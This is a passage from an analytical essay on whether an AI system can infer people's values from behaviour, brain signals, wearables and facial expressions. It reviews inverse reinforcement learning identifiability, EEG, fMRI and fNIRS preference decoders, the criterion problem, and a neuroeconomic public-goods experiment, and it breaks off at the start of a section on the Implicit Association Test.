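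Suppose that brain recordings from the party showed two competing processes in Ana, one responding to the sight of the wine and the other to thoughts of the next day, and that she drinks when the response to the wine is stronger. This would be progress, because the extra 2 points in the impulsive account could then refer to something physical, and we would have evidence against the idea that Ana calmly adds up everything she cares about. But the recordings would not show which process was the value and which was the error. Her response to the wine might be a craving she disowns or a pleasure she has good reason to keep. Her thoughts of the next day might be her considered judgement or a dread of disapproval that she would be glad to lose.

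We would need a criterion to choose between these readings, such as which process Ana would endorse after reflection. The recordings could help us apply the criterion, but we could not derive it from them. Proposals to infer the brain's own objectives would also need such a criterion.

### What modest assumptions can achieve

People infer one another's values every day, and they often agree. If Ana's sister sees her wince as she reaches for her third glass, she may well guess correctly what Ana wants. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people must therefore share normative assumptions. If so, developers may be able to build those assumptions into an AI system.

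A very small assumption about what people want is sometimes enough to separate their values from their mistakes. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players in which researchers assumed that a server wants to win the game. With this assumption and some limits on the form beliefs could take, the researchers could infer what servers believed about their chances with different serves. They concluded that distorted beliefs explained the players' poor choices. The method worked here because nobody seriously doubts that the players wanted to win.

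Systematic mistakes can even make a person's values easier to infer. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated a driver in traffic who had one of four reward functions. When she planned seven steps ahead, she merged in much the same way under all four, so an observer learned almost nothing about which one she had. When she planned only three steps ahead, she left the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed, and her behaviour removed about half of the observer's uncertainty.

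The observer has to know about the bias to benefit from it. When Chan and colleagues had the observer treat a systematic bias as random slips, its inference could be worse than none at all. The observer often did much better when it knew the type of bias, even without knowing its strength. They used simulated people because researchers have no true reward function for real people against which to check their inferences. Their results therefore show how much a correct assumption about the bias would help, but not how to find one.

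Another approach is to learn the link between behaviour and rewards from examples. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) trained a model on behaviour paired with known rewards, without any theory of how the behaviour came about. In one simulated task, a robot arm had to move an object to a goal, but in the demonstrations it only reached towards the goal without picking anything up. A robot trained on the inferred rewards closed 82% of the distance to the goal, compared with 90% for one trained on the true rewards. In a simpler reaching task, the method worked well even when the arm reached for the wrong place, as long as the error was regular enough to reverse.

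A model trained this way could in principle recognise a contrary planner, but the known rewards used in training came from the simulator. In Ana's case, somebody would have to label the third drink as a success or a lapse, and that label would contain the normative assumption. The method also requires the people it is applied to to behave like those in the training examples.

### How accurate the assumptions must be

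Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that no model of how preferences lead to behaviour will ever be completely right, since such a model would answer many of the main questions of psychology. Schwarzer and colleagues cite a proof that, in tasks where actions vary continuously, a tiny error in the model can produce an almost arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. This is a worst-case result and does not establish how large the error usually is. Simulations by Chan and colleagues are more encouraging, but each simulated person had only one bias.

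Researchers can also try to make people's behaviour match the model. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tested whether they could lead people to express their preferences the way an algorithm assumes. This may make the algorithm's inferences more accurate, but researchers still have to choose the model.

Sometimes even a perfect model of the person is not enough to separate values from mistakes. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, study people whose preferences change as a reward gets closer. In their example, joining a gym costs 1 point, exercising one step later costs 16, and the benefit a step after that is worth 30. The person divides any cost or reward *t* steps away by 1 + *t*. Before she joins, the whole plan is worth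 −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so she prefers it to going home, which is worth 0. Once she has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she would rather go home.

With the same reward function, she could do three different things, depending on how she handles this reversal. If she sticks to her plan, she joins and exercises. If she doesn't see the reversal coming, she joins and then goes home. If she foresees it, she never joins.

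Suppose we want an AI system to help her act as she would if she weighed the future consistently. Skalse and Abate prove that in nearly every environment, her behaviour leaves the reward function too ambiguous for this, even with unlimited data and exact knowledge of how she discounts the future. Some reward functions that predict the same behaviour imply different actions for a consistent planner. The proof deals with one environment at a time, so watching her in several might reduce the ambiguity. But an observer would still have to decide whether her plan or her later change of mind was the mistake.

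### How much has to be assumed

Interpreting Ana's third drink requires some assumptions that are much stronger than others. To reject the contrary account, we need only assume that people do not reliably defeat their own purposes, which hardly anyone would dispute. To choose between the skilled and impulsive accounts, we must decide whether her pleasure in the evening or her regret in the morning better reflects what she values. People disagree about such judgements. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently. In another study, people disagreed about which choices between gambles were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

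Defining a value as something a person would stand by after reflection is itself a normative assumption. If we accept it, whether Ana values sobriety depends on what she would conclude after careful thought. That conclusion would itself be behaviour, so a complete policy would include it. Much of the gap between the skilled and impulsive accounts then becomes a problem of missing data, although no camera can record reflection that Ana never does.

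We cannot learn from observation whether to accept this definition, or which conditions of reflection should count, such as how long Ana thinks, in what mood and with whom. Two observers with identical recordings could choose different conditions and reach opposite conclusions about whether the third drink was a mistake.

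## Reading preferences from brain and body signals

Behaviour alone cannot separate what people value from their mistakes, but sensors can also record what a person's brain and body do while she decides. Researchers then need a decoder, a model that estimates a mental state or preference from these signals. They train it on examples where they already have an answer, usually because the person chose something or pressed a button. What the decoder has learned to predict therefore matters as much as its accuracy.

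### Donoso's case for brain data

In *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, Donoso (2026) argues that developers should train AI models on brain recordings as well as text. Donoso works at the Lausanne company Ouroboros Neurotechnologies and so may have a commercial interest in the idea.

All voluntary actions start in the brain, but observable behavior, including text, speech and ratings, reflects only part of what the brain does over time. A brain scan gives an incomplete approximation of that activity. Donoso hypothesizes that the scan contains parts of it that never reach observable behavior, such as a hesitation, an effort of self-control or an alternative the person considered and dropped.

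The hypothesis requires more than the widely accepted claim that actions start in the brain. Words and choices lose information about what happens there, but so do brain scans. Ana could write a page about why she visits her mother every Sunday, and no scanner can yet extract anything so detailed. For brain data to help, B* has to contain something relevant to her values that her words and choices leave out. Donoso's paper is theoretical and reports no experiment on this.

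Three instruments matter most here. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. It is cheap, wearable and fast, but poor at showing where in the brain a signal comes from. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood flow and oxygen throughout the brain. It locates activity well, but it is slow and expensive, and the person has to lie still inside the machine. Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) uses a portable headband to shine infrared light through the skull and track blood flow near the brain's surface.

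Donoso's proposal for alignment is "reinforcement learning from human brain", which adds a brain signal to the method developers already use to train assistants on human feedback. Raters would wear an EEG cap or lie in a scanner while they judged a model's replies. Developers would then train the model to maximise this quantity, averaged over prompts *x* and replies *y*:

$$r(x,y) + \alpha\,B^{\text{valuation}}(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

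The first term is the score from an ordinary reward model. The second is a weight α times a number derived from activity in brain regions involved in valuation. The third penalizes the model being trained for moving too far from its starting version. Nobody could scan a rater for every reply produced in training, so a second model could learn to predict the brain signal, just as the reward model predicts ratings.

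The weight α determines how much the brain signal counts relative to the raters' judgments. Suppose reply A has a reward score of 2.0 and a brain signal of 0.3, while reply B has a score of 1.8 and a signal of 0.9. If α is 0.1, A wins by 2.03 to 1.89. If α is 0.5, B wins by 2.25 to 2.15. Neither the ratings nor the recordings can show which α is right, because choosing α means deciding whether to trust a person's verdict or her brain's response when they differ. That decision is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann described.

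Inferring a mental process from activity in a brain region is also not straightforward, as Donoso notes. According to the paper's survey, the ventral striatum, a structure deep in the brain, responds to expected rewards. It also responds when a person confirms a new rule, and it plays a part in seeking out novelty. If it becomes active while a rater reads a reply, she may like the reply, or the reply may have confirmed her guess about what the model would write.

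Donoso suggests more modest uses that avoid part of this difficulty. Developers could use signals of confidence to decide which ratings to trust, and signals of effort or self-control to identify the cases a rater found difficult or ambiguous. They would still rely on the ratings to determine which reply was better.

### Inferring the brain's own rewards

Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, consider a more ambitious idea, which is to work out the reward functions that the brain itself uses to learn. Neuroscientists have found that certain neurons that release dopamine fire more when an outcome is better than expected and less when it is worse. Reinforcement learning uses a matching quantity, the reward prediction error:

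$$\delta = r + \gamma V(\text{next}) - V(\text{now})$$

Here *r* is the reward just received, *V*(now) is the total reward the person expected beforehand, *V*(next) is what she still expects afterwards, and γ discounts later rewards. Mineault and colleagues suggest that researchers who could measure δ might be able to infer *r* from it.

To do so, they would also need to know what the person expected. Suppose Ana's dopamine neurons signal an error of +2 at her first mouthful of takeaway, she still expects 1 more unit of reward from the evening, and γ is 1. The mouthful was worth 6 units if she had expected 5, but 3 if she had expected 2. A pleasure she fully expected would produce no error signal, however much it meant to her.

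Mineault and colleagues list further complications. The brain has many separate rewards, including food, sleep, affection and social recognition. Some become less rewarding as a person gets more of them, like water once she is no longer thirsty, and all may change over a lifetime. The best-understood example of a learned reward comes from songbirds. A young bird memorises its tutor's song, and its dopamine neurons then fire in bursts when its own singing sounds better than expected. This is encouraging because the bird learned the standard from another bird rather than inheriting it. Researchers know much less about how people come to find abstract things rewarding.

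Another approach compares the brain with artificial neural networks trained for different purposes, in the hope that the closest match will reveal the brain's purpose. So far, the comparison has not distinguished well enough between possible purposes. Mineault and colleagues cite a study of English speakers listening to podcasts, in which a network trained to predict the next word and one trained to translate German into English predicted the listeners' brain activity equally well. Scores on a leading set of tests for models of vision also barely changed in six years. The identifiability problem that affects choices therefore also affects brain data. Better tests may reduce it, so at least part of it is a limit of data.

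Even a complete account of the brain's rewards would not describe what a person values. Mineault and colleagues mention that the reward from food never fully saturates, and that some researchers blame the obesity epidemic on this and the wide supply of very palatable food. Someone trying to lose weight would not want an AI system acting for her to adopt that reward function. Mineault and colleagues accept this in general terms and recommend copying only the brain's beneficial properties. Their roadmap also describes a proposal by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes to find the innate drives behind human social and moral intuitions, make some edits and build the result into AI. But making those edits requires a standard that the drives themselves cannot provide.

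### Predicting a choice before the person faces it

In *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences Without Choices*, Smith, Bernheim and colleagues (2013) tested whether brain activity could predict choices that people did not yet know they would make. They recruited 35 people, who fasted for four hours and then lay in an fMRI scanner while looking at pictures of 100 snacks. Each picture appeared three times, for just under three seconds each time. The participants knew they would have to eat at least three spoonfuls of one snack, but not that they would be asked to choose between snacks. After the scan, the researchers unexpectedly asked them to pick one snack from each of 50 pairs. The researchers excluded eight people who had moved their heads too much, which left 27.

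For each person, the researchers fitted a model to 48 of the pairs, used it to predict her choices in the other two, and repeated this with different pairs left out. For just over half of the people, the predictions were right 68.2% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. For everyone else, accuracy was below 60% and not significantly better than guessing. The 68.2% therefore covers only the people for whom the method worked, and a new person would have about an even chance of being one of them.

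Where the method worked, its predicted probabilities also tracked how often people chose a snack. When the predicted probability was 10 percentage points higher, people chose the snack about 8 points more often. Predictions of how much the whole group liked a snack were more accurate than predictions for individuals, even with all 27 people included, because averaging removed much of the noise. This makes the method more promising for an economist studying a population than for an AI assistant serving one person.

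The main strength of this experiment is that participants made no decisions in the scanner. Brain activity during a decision can also predict the decision, but an observer could learn the same thing by waiting a second to see what the person picks.

### Satisfaction with an image

People with conditions such as amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which destroys the nerve cells that control movement, may have clear preferences but no easy way to type or say them. In *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) investigated whether EEG could let such people guide an image generator.

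The researchers tested the idea on ten healthy people, who each completed 130 trials. In each trial, the participant read a prompt, looked at an image that an AI model had made from it, and pressed a button to show whether she was satisfied. She then rated the image again, and the researchers excluded any trial in which the two ratings differed. The best decoder predicted the rating correctly 80.7% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. It used two seconds of EEG ending 0.3 seconds before the button press, to exclude most of the activity that prepares a finger to move. Accuracy fell most, to about 76%, when the researchers removed the electrodes at the front of the head.

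This is good evidence that EEG reflects satisfaction when people have a settled opinion. But the researchers excluded inconsistent ratings, which removed the cases where people wavered and a single button press is least informative. They explain that ambiguous judgements do not produce a signal distinct enough to decode. The participants were also about to report their satisfaction, so the experiment does not show that EEG would reveal satisfaction in someone looking at images without expecting to rate them.

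The researchers then used the decoder to improve the images. Whenever it classified a person as dissatisfied, a second AI model critiqued the image and rewrote the prompt, and the generator produced a new image. The share of images that people found satisfactory rose from 65% to 92% with GPT-4o's image generator, and from 3% to 28% with Stable Diffusion XL, an older generator.

It is unclear how much of this improvement came from the EEG. The second model could see both the image and the original prompt, so it might have noticed without the EEG that the prompt asked for seven ice cubes and the image showed only five. Zhang and colleagues compare the final images with the first attempts. To measure what the EEG added, they would have to compare the final images with images made after the same number of rewrites without EEG, or after rewrites triggered by a button press.

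### Training robots on error signals

When people notice a mistake, their EEG shows a characteristic response called an error-related potential. It appears without any effort on their part, which makes it attractive as a form of implicit feedback, meaning reactions that a person gives without intending to instruct the system. Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, used it to train a simulated robot arm. Their decoder estimates the probability that a stretch of EEG contains an error response, and converts this into a reward:

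$$\text{reward} = 1 - p(\text{error})$$

A movement with a 20% chance of having provoked an error response earns a reward of 0.8, and one with a 90% chance earns 0.1. The researchers combined this reward with another for finishing the task and a penalty for collisions.

The arm had to carry a can to a goal past several obstacles. Late in training, it succeeded 39% of the time with the brain-based reward and never succeeded with only the rewards for finishing and avoiding collisions. It succeeded 54% of the time with a detailed, hand-designed reward.

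In a follow-up, *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, Kim, Shin and Jang (2025) changed the formula to 0.5 − *p*(error), so that a probable error counts as a penalty, and varied the weight on the brain signal. The arm succeeded 22% of the time without the signal, 37% with a weight of 0.3 and 14% with a weight of 0.5. At 0.5, it had fewer collisions but seldom finished the task, perhaps because noise in the signal made it too cautious.

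In both experiments, the EEG came from an older public dataset, recorded while 12 people watched a different, physical robot do things they did not expect. The researchers replayed those recordings during training, and nobody watched the simulated arm. Because the recorded responses were not reactions to the simulated arm, they can guide it only if someone matches the error responses to bad simulated movements, and that person must already know which movements are bad. The only detail given in the follow-up is that the recorded segments were "streamed sequentially". The experiments therefore show that an algorithm can learn from a reward this noisy, but not that the arm learned what the 12 people wanted.

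*Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (Kim, 2025), a master's thesis on the first experiment, explains that the method is ultimately meant to capture preferences that programmers find hard to write into a reward function. For example, people tend to like a robot to keep some distance from obstacles, even if its route is longer. People know this kind of thing but rarely spell it out. But the researchers scored the arm on its successes, its collisions and how closely it followed a path they had chosen, so the results do not show whether anyone liked the way it moved.

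### Blood flow and an agent's performance

Blood flow changes more slowly than electrical activity, so fNIRS is better suited to sustained states than to sudden surprises. The short paper *Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance* (2025) proposed that blood flow at the front of a person's brain varies with how well an AI agent performs. *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (Santaniello, Russell and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 25 people, who watched or controlled a robot arm, a simulated lunar lander and the video game Flappy Bird.

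The decoder's average F1 score, which accounts for both false alarms and misses, was 67% for telling good performance from bad (chance was 50%) and 46% for sorting performance into three levels (chance was 33%). On people whose data it had not seen in training, it did about as well as guessing. Adding some training data from the new person raised the two-level scores to between 52% and 57%. A product based on this method would need to be calibrated on each user and would still make many mistakes.

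The newest of these studies, *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (Santaniello, Brower and colleagues, 2026), used brain recordings from 21 people to help train a simulated robot arm. Adding the brain signal to the arm's estimates of each action's long-run value made the arm learn faster, while adding it to the arm's reward had little or no effect. The advantage shrank when the researchers deliberately corrupted the decoder's output, so it depended on what the decoder had picked up from the recordings.

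The decoder had detected how closely the robot's actions matched those of programs that could already do the task. Santaniello and colleagues acknowledge that labels based on this match may not reflect what the participants thought. If a participant admired a slow, careful movement that the programs would not have made, the researchers would have trained the decoder to treat her admiration as a sign of failure. Values could not be labeled this way, because no program already has the right answers about them.

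### Pulse, skin and gaze

A wristband can measure pulse and skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats, and a camera can track eye movements. Smith and colleagues hoped that brain scans would eventually show which body signals were worth using, since pupil size and skin conductance are much easier to record than fMRI. Donoso proposes adding eye movements, heart rate, skin conductance and facial muscle activity to brain recordings, as clues to well-being, surprise, stress, attention, conflict and mental effort.

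These are states, and inferring a preference from a state takes a further step. If Ana's pulse quickens as her mother gets up from the table, Ana may be afraid her mother will fall, annoyed that her mother refused help, or straining to hold her arm. The change in pulse could be a useful prompt to ask Ana what is happening, but it is consistent with opposite views of what a helper should do.

Gaze is more specific, because it is directed at something. Donoso suggests using eye tracking to match a rater's brain signals to particular parts of a reply, so that a developer could tell which sentence provoked a reaction. Mineault and colleagues describe research on training vision models to attend to the parts of an image that people look at or mark as important. In one project, people clicked on the important parts, and the resulting models relied less on fragile visual details. Attention is a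 good guide for recognising objects, because it usually falls on whatever identifies the object. It would be a less reliable sign of approval, because readers also stare at sentences they strongly object to.

### How far this is from fairness or loyalty

The decoders learned to predict quite different things, none of which was a value.

| Study | Signal | What the decoder predicted | Source of the correct answers |
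|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | fMRI | Which of two snacks a person would pick | Her choices |
| Zhang and colleagues | EEG | Whether she was satisfied with an image | Her button presses |
| Kim and colleagues | EEG | Whether she had just seen a robot make an error | The design of an earlier experiment |
| Santaniello and colleagues | fNIRS | How well an AI agent was performing | Programs that could already do the task |

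The snack experiment comes closest to measuring what someone wants. But a snack is a simple, immediate pleasure for one person, and a picture is enough to bring it to mind. Loyalty lasts for years, involves other people and often requires giving up an immediate pleasure. Ana shows loyalty when she takes the bus to her mother's flat after a week of night shifts, yet a scan that morning might well show a stronger response to a picture of her bed than to one of her mother.

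Some evidence suggests that the brain values very different things in a similar way. Donoso cites research in which activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, tracked the value of goods regardless of their category. If this extended to moral matters, a decoder trained on brain responses to snacks might also detect how much someone values fairness. But a common scale would discard the same information as a reward score does. It might show that Ana cares as much about sparing her mother embarrassment as about a week's holiday, without showing why, or what sparing her would involve.

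Error signals are a less direct measure of preferences, because they depend on what a person expects. Suppose a care robot lifts Ana's mother out of her chair without waiting for her to try by herself. The first time, Ana's EEG might show a strong error response. By the twentieth time, she would expect it and the response might be much weaker, even if she objected just as much. She might also show an error response if the robot surprised her by being unusually considerate. A system rewarded for avoiding her error responses would therefore learn to be predictable, which is often desirable in a robot, but it would not necessarily learn to be kind.

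Mineault and colleagues list moral judgement among the areas where brain data might be most useful, because people find it hard to label. They cite one attempt to fine-tune language models on fMRI recordings of people making moral decisions, which showed no benefit. The dataset was small, so the researchers may only have needed more recordings. Mineault and colleagues think that improving large models this way would take at least tens of hours of scanning per person, and ideally hundreds.

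### Compared with a plain question

Brain and body signals are worth collecting only if they add something to what a person would have said if asked, and none of the following experiments shows that they do. Smith and colleagues say they did not test this. They asked participants how much they liked each snack, but only after the choices, and left the comparison for later work. Zhang and colleagues scored their decoder against participants' button-press answers to a plain question, so it could at best reproduce those answers, and it got about one in five wrong. Kim and colleagues compared brain signals with programmed rewards, and Santaniello and colleagues list a comparison with other forms of human feedback as future work.

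Smith and colleagues point out that people answering hypothetical questions overstate what they would pay and favour options that seem virtuous. They also cite earlier studies suggesting that biological measures may improve on people's own reports, because automatic processes that people are unaware of influence their choices. The bias towards virtuous answers is likely to be strongest on subjects such as fairness and loyalty, so a signal without that bias would be most useful there. But it would be useful mainly for predicting what people will do. If Ana says she wants to be patient with her mother, and a scan correctly predicts that she will snap at her, Ana's answer may still be the better guide to what she values.

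Asking people what they prefer is faster and cheaper than reading it from their brain signals. According to Mineault and colleagues, speech conveys about 39 bits of information per second, while the leading fNIRS result in their survey is 0.078 bits per second, or about 13 seconds for the equivalent of one yes or no. Some EEG systems reach almost 17 bits per second, but only when people deliberately spell out words by looking at flickering symbols, which is another way of answering a question. Mineault and colleagues conclude that brain data is worth collecting when it becomes cheaper than behavioural data for the same information, or when behaviour cannot supply the information at all.

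People who cannot speak or move are the clearest example of the second situation. A decoder that is right four times out of five could be much better for them than having no way to answer, but researchers would have to show that a decoder tested on healthy students also works for them.

For everyone else, a fair test would need a standard separate from people's initial answers. Researchers could ask people what they want, record their signals, then find out weeks later, after they had lived with the result and thought about it, whether they still endorsed it. If the answers and signals together predicted that later judgment better than the answers alone, the signals would have captured something about values that a plain question missed.

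## When a sensor and the person disagree

In *AI devices that see, listen and record* (July 2026), the CNN reporter Lisa Eadicicco describes wearing the Bee, an Amazon wristband that records conversations and offers advice. During a board game night, she mentioned she was moving to a new apartment in the fall. The app later reminded her to book movers for October, which she found useful. Although Eadicicco says she was not anxious, the app also inferred from her words that the move was making her anxious about "stability" and her "sense of home", and it suggested that she photograph a favourite corner of her current place.

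Amazon replied that the Bee's insights can be less precise early on, when it has little context, and that users can mark some of them as inaccurate. Marking insights this way treats the wearer's judgment as correct, which is reasonable for a product. But if Eadicicco had been anxious without noticing, she would have marked a true insight as false. Without some way to show that a device was right and its wearer wrong, sensors could at best reproduce what people already say about themselves.

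### The criterion problem

A decoder's criterion is the measure that supplies the correct answers in training and testing, such as the button presses and choices in the brain studies.

When developers train a decoder to match people's reports or choices, they test it on further reports or choices. Its measured accuracy is how often it agrees with people, so every disagreement counts as the decoder's mistake. If a decoder matches what people say 80% of the time, that score is no reason to trust it over them in the other 20%. So a disagreement alone doesn't show that the decoder has discovered a hidden value, however accurate the decoder is.

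A decoder can still correct random slips. Suppose Ana rates 200 pictures and presses the wrong button for a random 10% of them. Her slips have no pattern to learn, so a decoder trained on all 200 ratings could be right more often than her button presses are. If it disagreed with one of her ratings, she could look at the picture again and might well change her answer.

Systematic errors are harder to correct. If Ana always answers questions about her mother as she thinks a dutiful daughter should, a decoder trained on those answers will learn to predict the dutiful answer. Someone would need evidence from outside the training data to find out that her answers were wrong.

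### Correcting one measure with another

Scientists faced a similar problem when they first tried to measure temperature. Barwich and Chang (2015) explain in *Sensory Measurements* that nobody could check whether mercury expands evenly as it warms without a thermometer they already trusted. Thermometers filled with different liquids also disagreed. In an example from NYU's lecture notes on *Inventing Temperature*, Hasok Chang's history of the subject, the thermometers matched at 0 and 100 degrees, but when mercury read 50, alcohol read 44 and water read 26.

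Scientists first trusted mercury thermometers without full justification and used them to study heat. Their findings persuaded them that gas thermometers were better, so they used those to correct mercury ones. Around 1850, William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, defined temperature from theory, and scientists concluded that gas thermometers were only approximately right. *How scientists made temperature measurable*, by Granados Mateo, describes how Victor Regnault chose the type of thermometer whose readings were most consistent, without final proof that they were correct.

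Agreement among several methods could also be evidence against another method that disagreed with them. The porcelain maker Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of kilns by how much pieces of clay shrank. Others measured heat by how long a hot object took to cool, how much ice it melted, or how much it warmed cold water. These methods agreed reasonably well with one another but not with Wedgwood's, and scientists eventually abandoned his.

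Barwich and Chang argue that the same approach works for measures that depend on human reports. In one of their examples, people fail to report odours in a scratch-and-sniff test. A second test, which requires no words, measures whether they sniff differently when they meet a bad smell. If they do, their noses are probably working and the problem lies elsewhere. The bodily signal adds information that their answers did not give.

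Several measures could count against Eadicicco's denial in the same way. If she had been sleeping badly and putting off the paperwork for the new apartment, and friends who knew nothing about the Bee had noticed that she was on edge, her denial would be the one measure inconsistent with the others, as Wedgwood's clay was.

This works only if the measures could have gone wrong independently. If two apps used language models trained on the same articles about the stress of moving, both might label her anxious whether or not she was. Decoders trained on people's reports would also tend to repeat the errors in those reports.

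Philosophers disagree about how far the comparison with thermometers applies. Barwich and Chang quote Eran Tal, who doubts that researchers can improve well-being questionnaires the way they improved thermometers. In *Is Quantitative Measurement in the Human Sciences Doomed?*, Larroulet Philippi (2024) considers the objection that a person can be more or less happy, but happiness has no amounts to measure. He concludes that this objection gives optimists about measurement no good reason to give up, though they still have a great deal to prove.

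*Measure Development and the Hermeneutic Task* argues that scientists can't standardise the meaning of quality of life as they can the meaning of temperature. Physicists were free to define temperature in whatever way made their theories work best. But if researchers redefined what Ana means by her mother's independence until their instruments gave matching results, they would no longer be measuring what she cares about. So although several measures may establish that someone is anxious, they are less likely to establish what she values.

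### Later regret

Another possible check is whether people later regret their choices. If Eadicicco moved in October and then wished she had photographed her old home, the Bee's inference would seem more likely to be right. But one such case would prove little, because noisy neighbours might have made her homesick, or the Bee's message might have given her the idea.

Comparing many people, as in the test suggested above for brain signals, would be more informative. Researchers could check whether the devices' readings predicted regret among people who had all said they felt fine about moving, provided the wearers never saw the results.

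But regret is also self-reported, and a later report is not always better than an earlier one. After a bad night, Ana might regret keeping her mother out of a care home, then be glad of it a week later. Researchers would have to decide which answer to believe, as they would with her third glass of wine.

### An experiment where the truth was known

In *Using Neural Measures of Economic Value to Solve the Public Goods Free-Rider Problem* (2009), Krajbich, Camerer and colleagues avoided the criterion problem by telling people how much something was worth to them. They studied public goods, such as a clean environment, which benefit everyone in a group whether or not they help pay. If the people who say they want the good most have to pay the most, everyone has a reason to understate how much they want it.

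Ten people each completed 50 trials in an fMRI scanner. In each trial, a screen showed how much real money the participant would gain if their group got an abstract public good. The amount was either low (up to $2) or high ($8 to $10). The good cost $5 per member, and groups had 5 to 25 members. Participants then reported whether their value was high or low, and they were free to lie.

The group got the good if the reported values added up to more than the cost. The scans did not affect this decision, but they did affect how much each person paid:

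| | Scanner reads "high" | Scanner reads "low" |
|---|---|---|
| Person reports "high" | Pays $1 | Pays $16 |
| Person reports "low" | Pays $30 | Receives $20 |

Everyone's payment was then adjusted by the same amount so that the total equaled the cost. If the scanner is right 60% of the time, someone with a high value pays an average of $7 if they tell the truth (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 16) and $10 if they lie (0.6 × 30 − 0.4 × 20). Someone with a low value pays an average of nothing if they tell the truth and $10 if they lie.

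Participants told the truth 99.5% of the time when their value was high and 96.5% of the time when it was low. The groups obtained 93% of the best possible benefit. The researchers calculated that the best mechanism without scans would have obtained 23% if it had to give people an incentive to be honest, cover the cost and leave nobody expecting to lose.

The scanner classified values correctly only 56% of the time, with a standard error of 4 percentage points, so it may have done no better than guessing. It had been right 60% of the time in an earlier calibration with 14 people. The researchers told participants about the 60% and gave them no feedback, and participants guessed that it would classify their values correctly 64% of the time. Their incentive to be honest depended on this belief, because those with high values would have expected to gain by lying if they had thought the scanner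 was right less than about 55% of the time.

According to Krajbich's doctoral thesis (2011), the researchers explained beforehand, with worked calculations, that telling the truth would pay best. The experiment therefore shows that people respond to an incentive they understand, but not that they would have worked out themselves that honesty paid best.

A scanner that is wrong 44% of the time would be a poor substitute for asking people what they want. But a weak signal can still encourage people to answer honestly, because they know that lying is more likely than telling the truth to cost them money. Krajbich also proves that, in theory, any signal known to be informative could create this incentive.

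However, the scanner's errors cost some honest people money. It misread 221 of the 500 trials. When it misread an honest person who placed a low value on the good, and the group got the good, she had to pay $30 instead of receiving $20 (before the adjustment) for something worth at most $2 to her. Participants could not opt out of individual trials. The scanner fell short of the roughly 60% accuracy needed to guarantee that everyone would gain on average. In the laboratory, participants still went home with an average of $73. A government that used such a scheme would be fining people for brain readings they could not dispute.

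The scheme also deals only with lying. Participants knew what the good was worth to them because they had just read it on a screen. The threat of a tax would not help someone who is mistaken about her own values to understand them, and it could make her report less accurate. If Ana had to say how much she values keeping her mother at home, and she knew that the scanner tended to read "low" after a week of night shifts, she would have a financial reason to say "low", whatever she believed.

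### Faces and feelings

Krajbich and colleagues suggest that pupil dilation or facial muscle activity might work in place of a brain scan. Researchers have disputed for decades whether faces are informative enough. In a 2019 paper, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues reviewed the evidence for the common belief that anger, sadness, happiness, disgust, fear and surprise each have a distinctive facial expression. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, they examined more than 1,000 published findings and concluded that typical studies miss how much people vary in showing and interpreting emotions.

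Barrett told The Times, in *Scientists frown at technology's ability to read facial expressions* (2019), that people scowl only about 25% of the time when they are angry. They also scowl for other reasons, such as concentration. Suppose a camera records Ana at 400 moments, and she is angry at 40 of them. If she scowls at a quarter of the angry moments and a tenth of the others, she scowls 10 times in anger and 36 times for other reasons. A system that treated every scowl as anger would be wrong about 36 of the 46 scowls and miss 30 of her 40 angry moments.

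*Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (2021) analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Of 13 emotions, the actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with even moderate consistency. But acted faces may be a poor guide to real ones. In *Faking It Isn't Making It* (2025), Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo criticise the field's reliance on posed expressions and argue that researchers have confused what people feel with how their faces look to others.

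*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024) is more favourable to reading faces. People in North America, Europe and Japan were recorded reacting to 2,185 videos. The average facial expression in response to a video was a very good predictor of how people felt about it on average. But individuals' expressions varied widely, only partly because they felt different things. As with the brain scans of people looking at snacks, the signal described groups much better than individuals.

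Studies in this area usually treat a person's own report or an observer's judgement as the correct answer. *MER 2026* (Lian, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes an emotion-recognition competition that uses both. In one part, 30 people wearing brain sensors used a joystick to report their feelings as they watched videos. In another, annotators judged what a silent listener in a clip was feeling, and the majority vote was taken as correct. The organisers had already rejected annotators who often disagreed with the majority in a trial run.

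A third part asked systems to predict which of two descriptions of a person's emotions annotators would prefer. The organisers collected 1,000 examples but kept only the 379 on which annotators agreed that one description was better. The best system they tested matched the annotators' preference on 79% of these. That score excludes the other 621 examples, where people found the emotion hardest to judge. Even a perfect score would only have shown that a system agreed with the annotators, since nobody asked the person in the clip what they felt.

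### The Implicit Association Test

Anthony Greenwald and colleagues introduced the Implicit Association Test (IAT) in 1998 to detect attitudes that people do not report. It times people as they sort words and pictures with two keys. In the race version, Black faces share a key with pleasant words in one round and with unpleasant words in another. Someone who sorts faster in the round with unpleasant words is scored as biased against Black people, even if she says she has no such bias.

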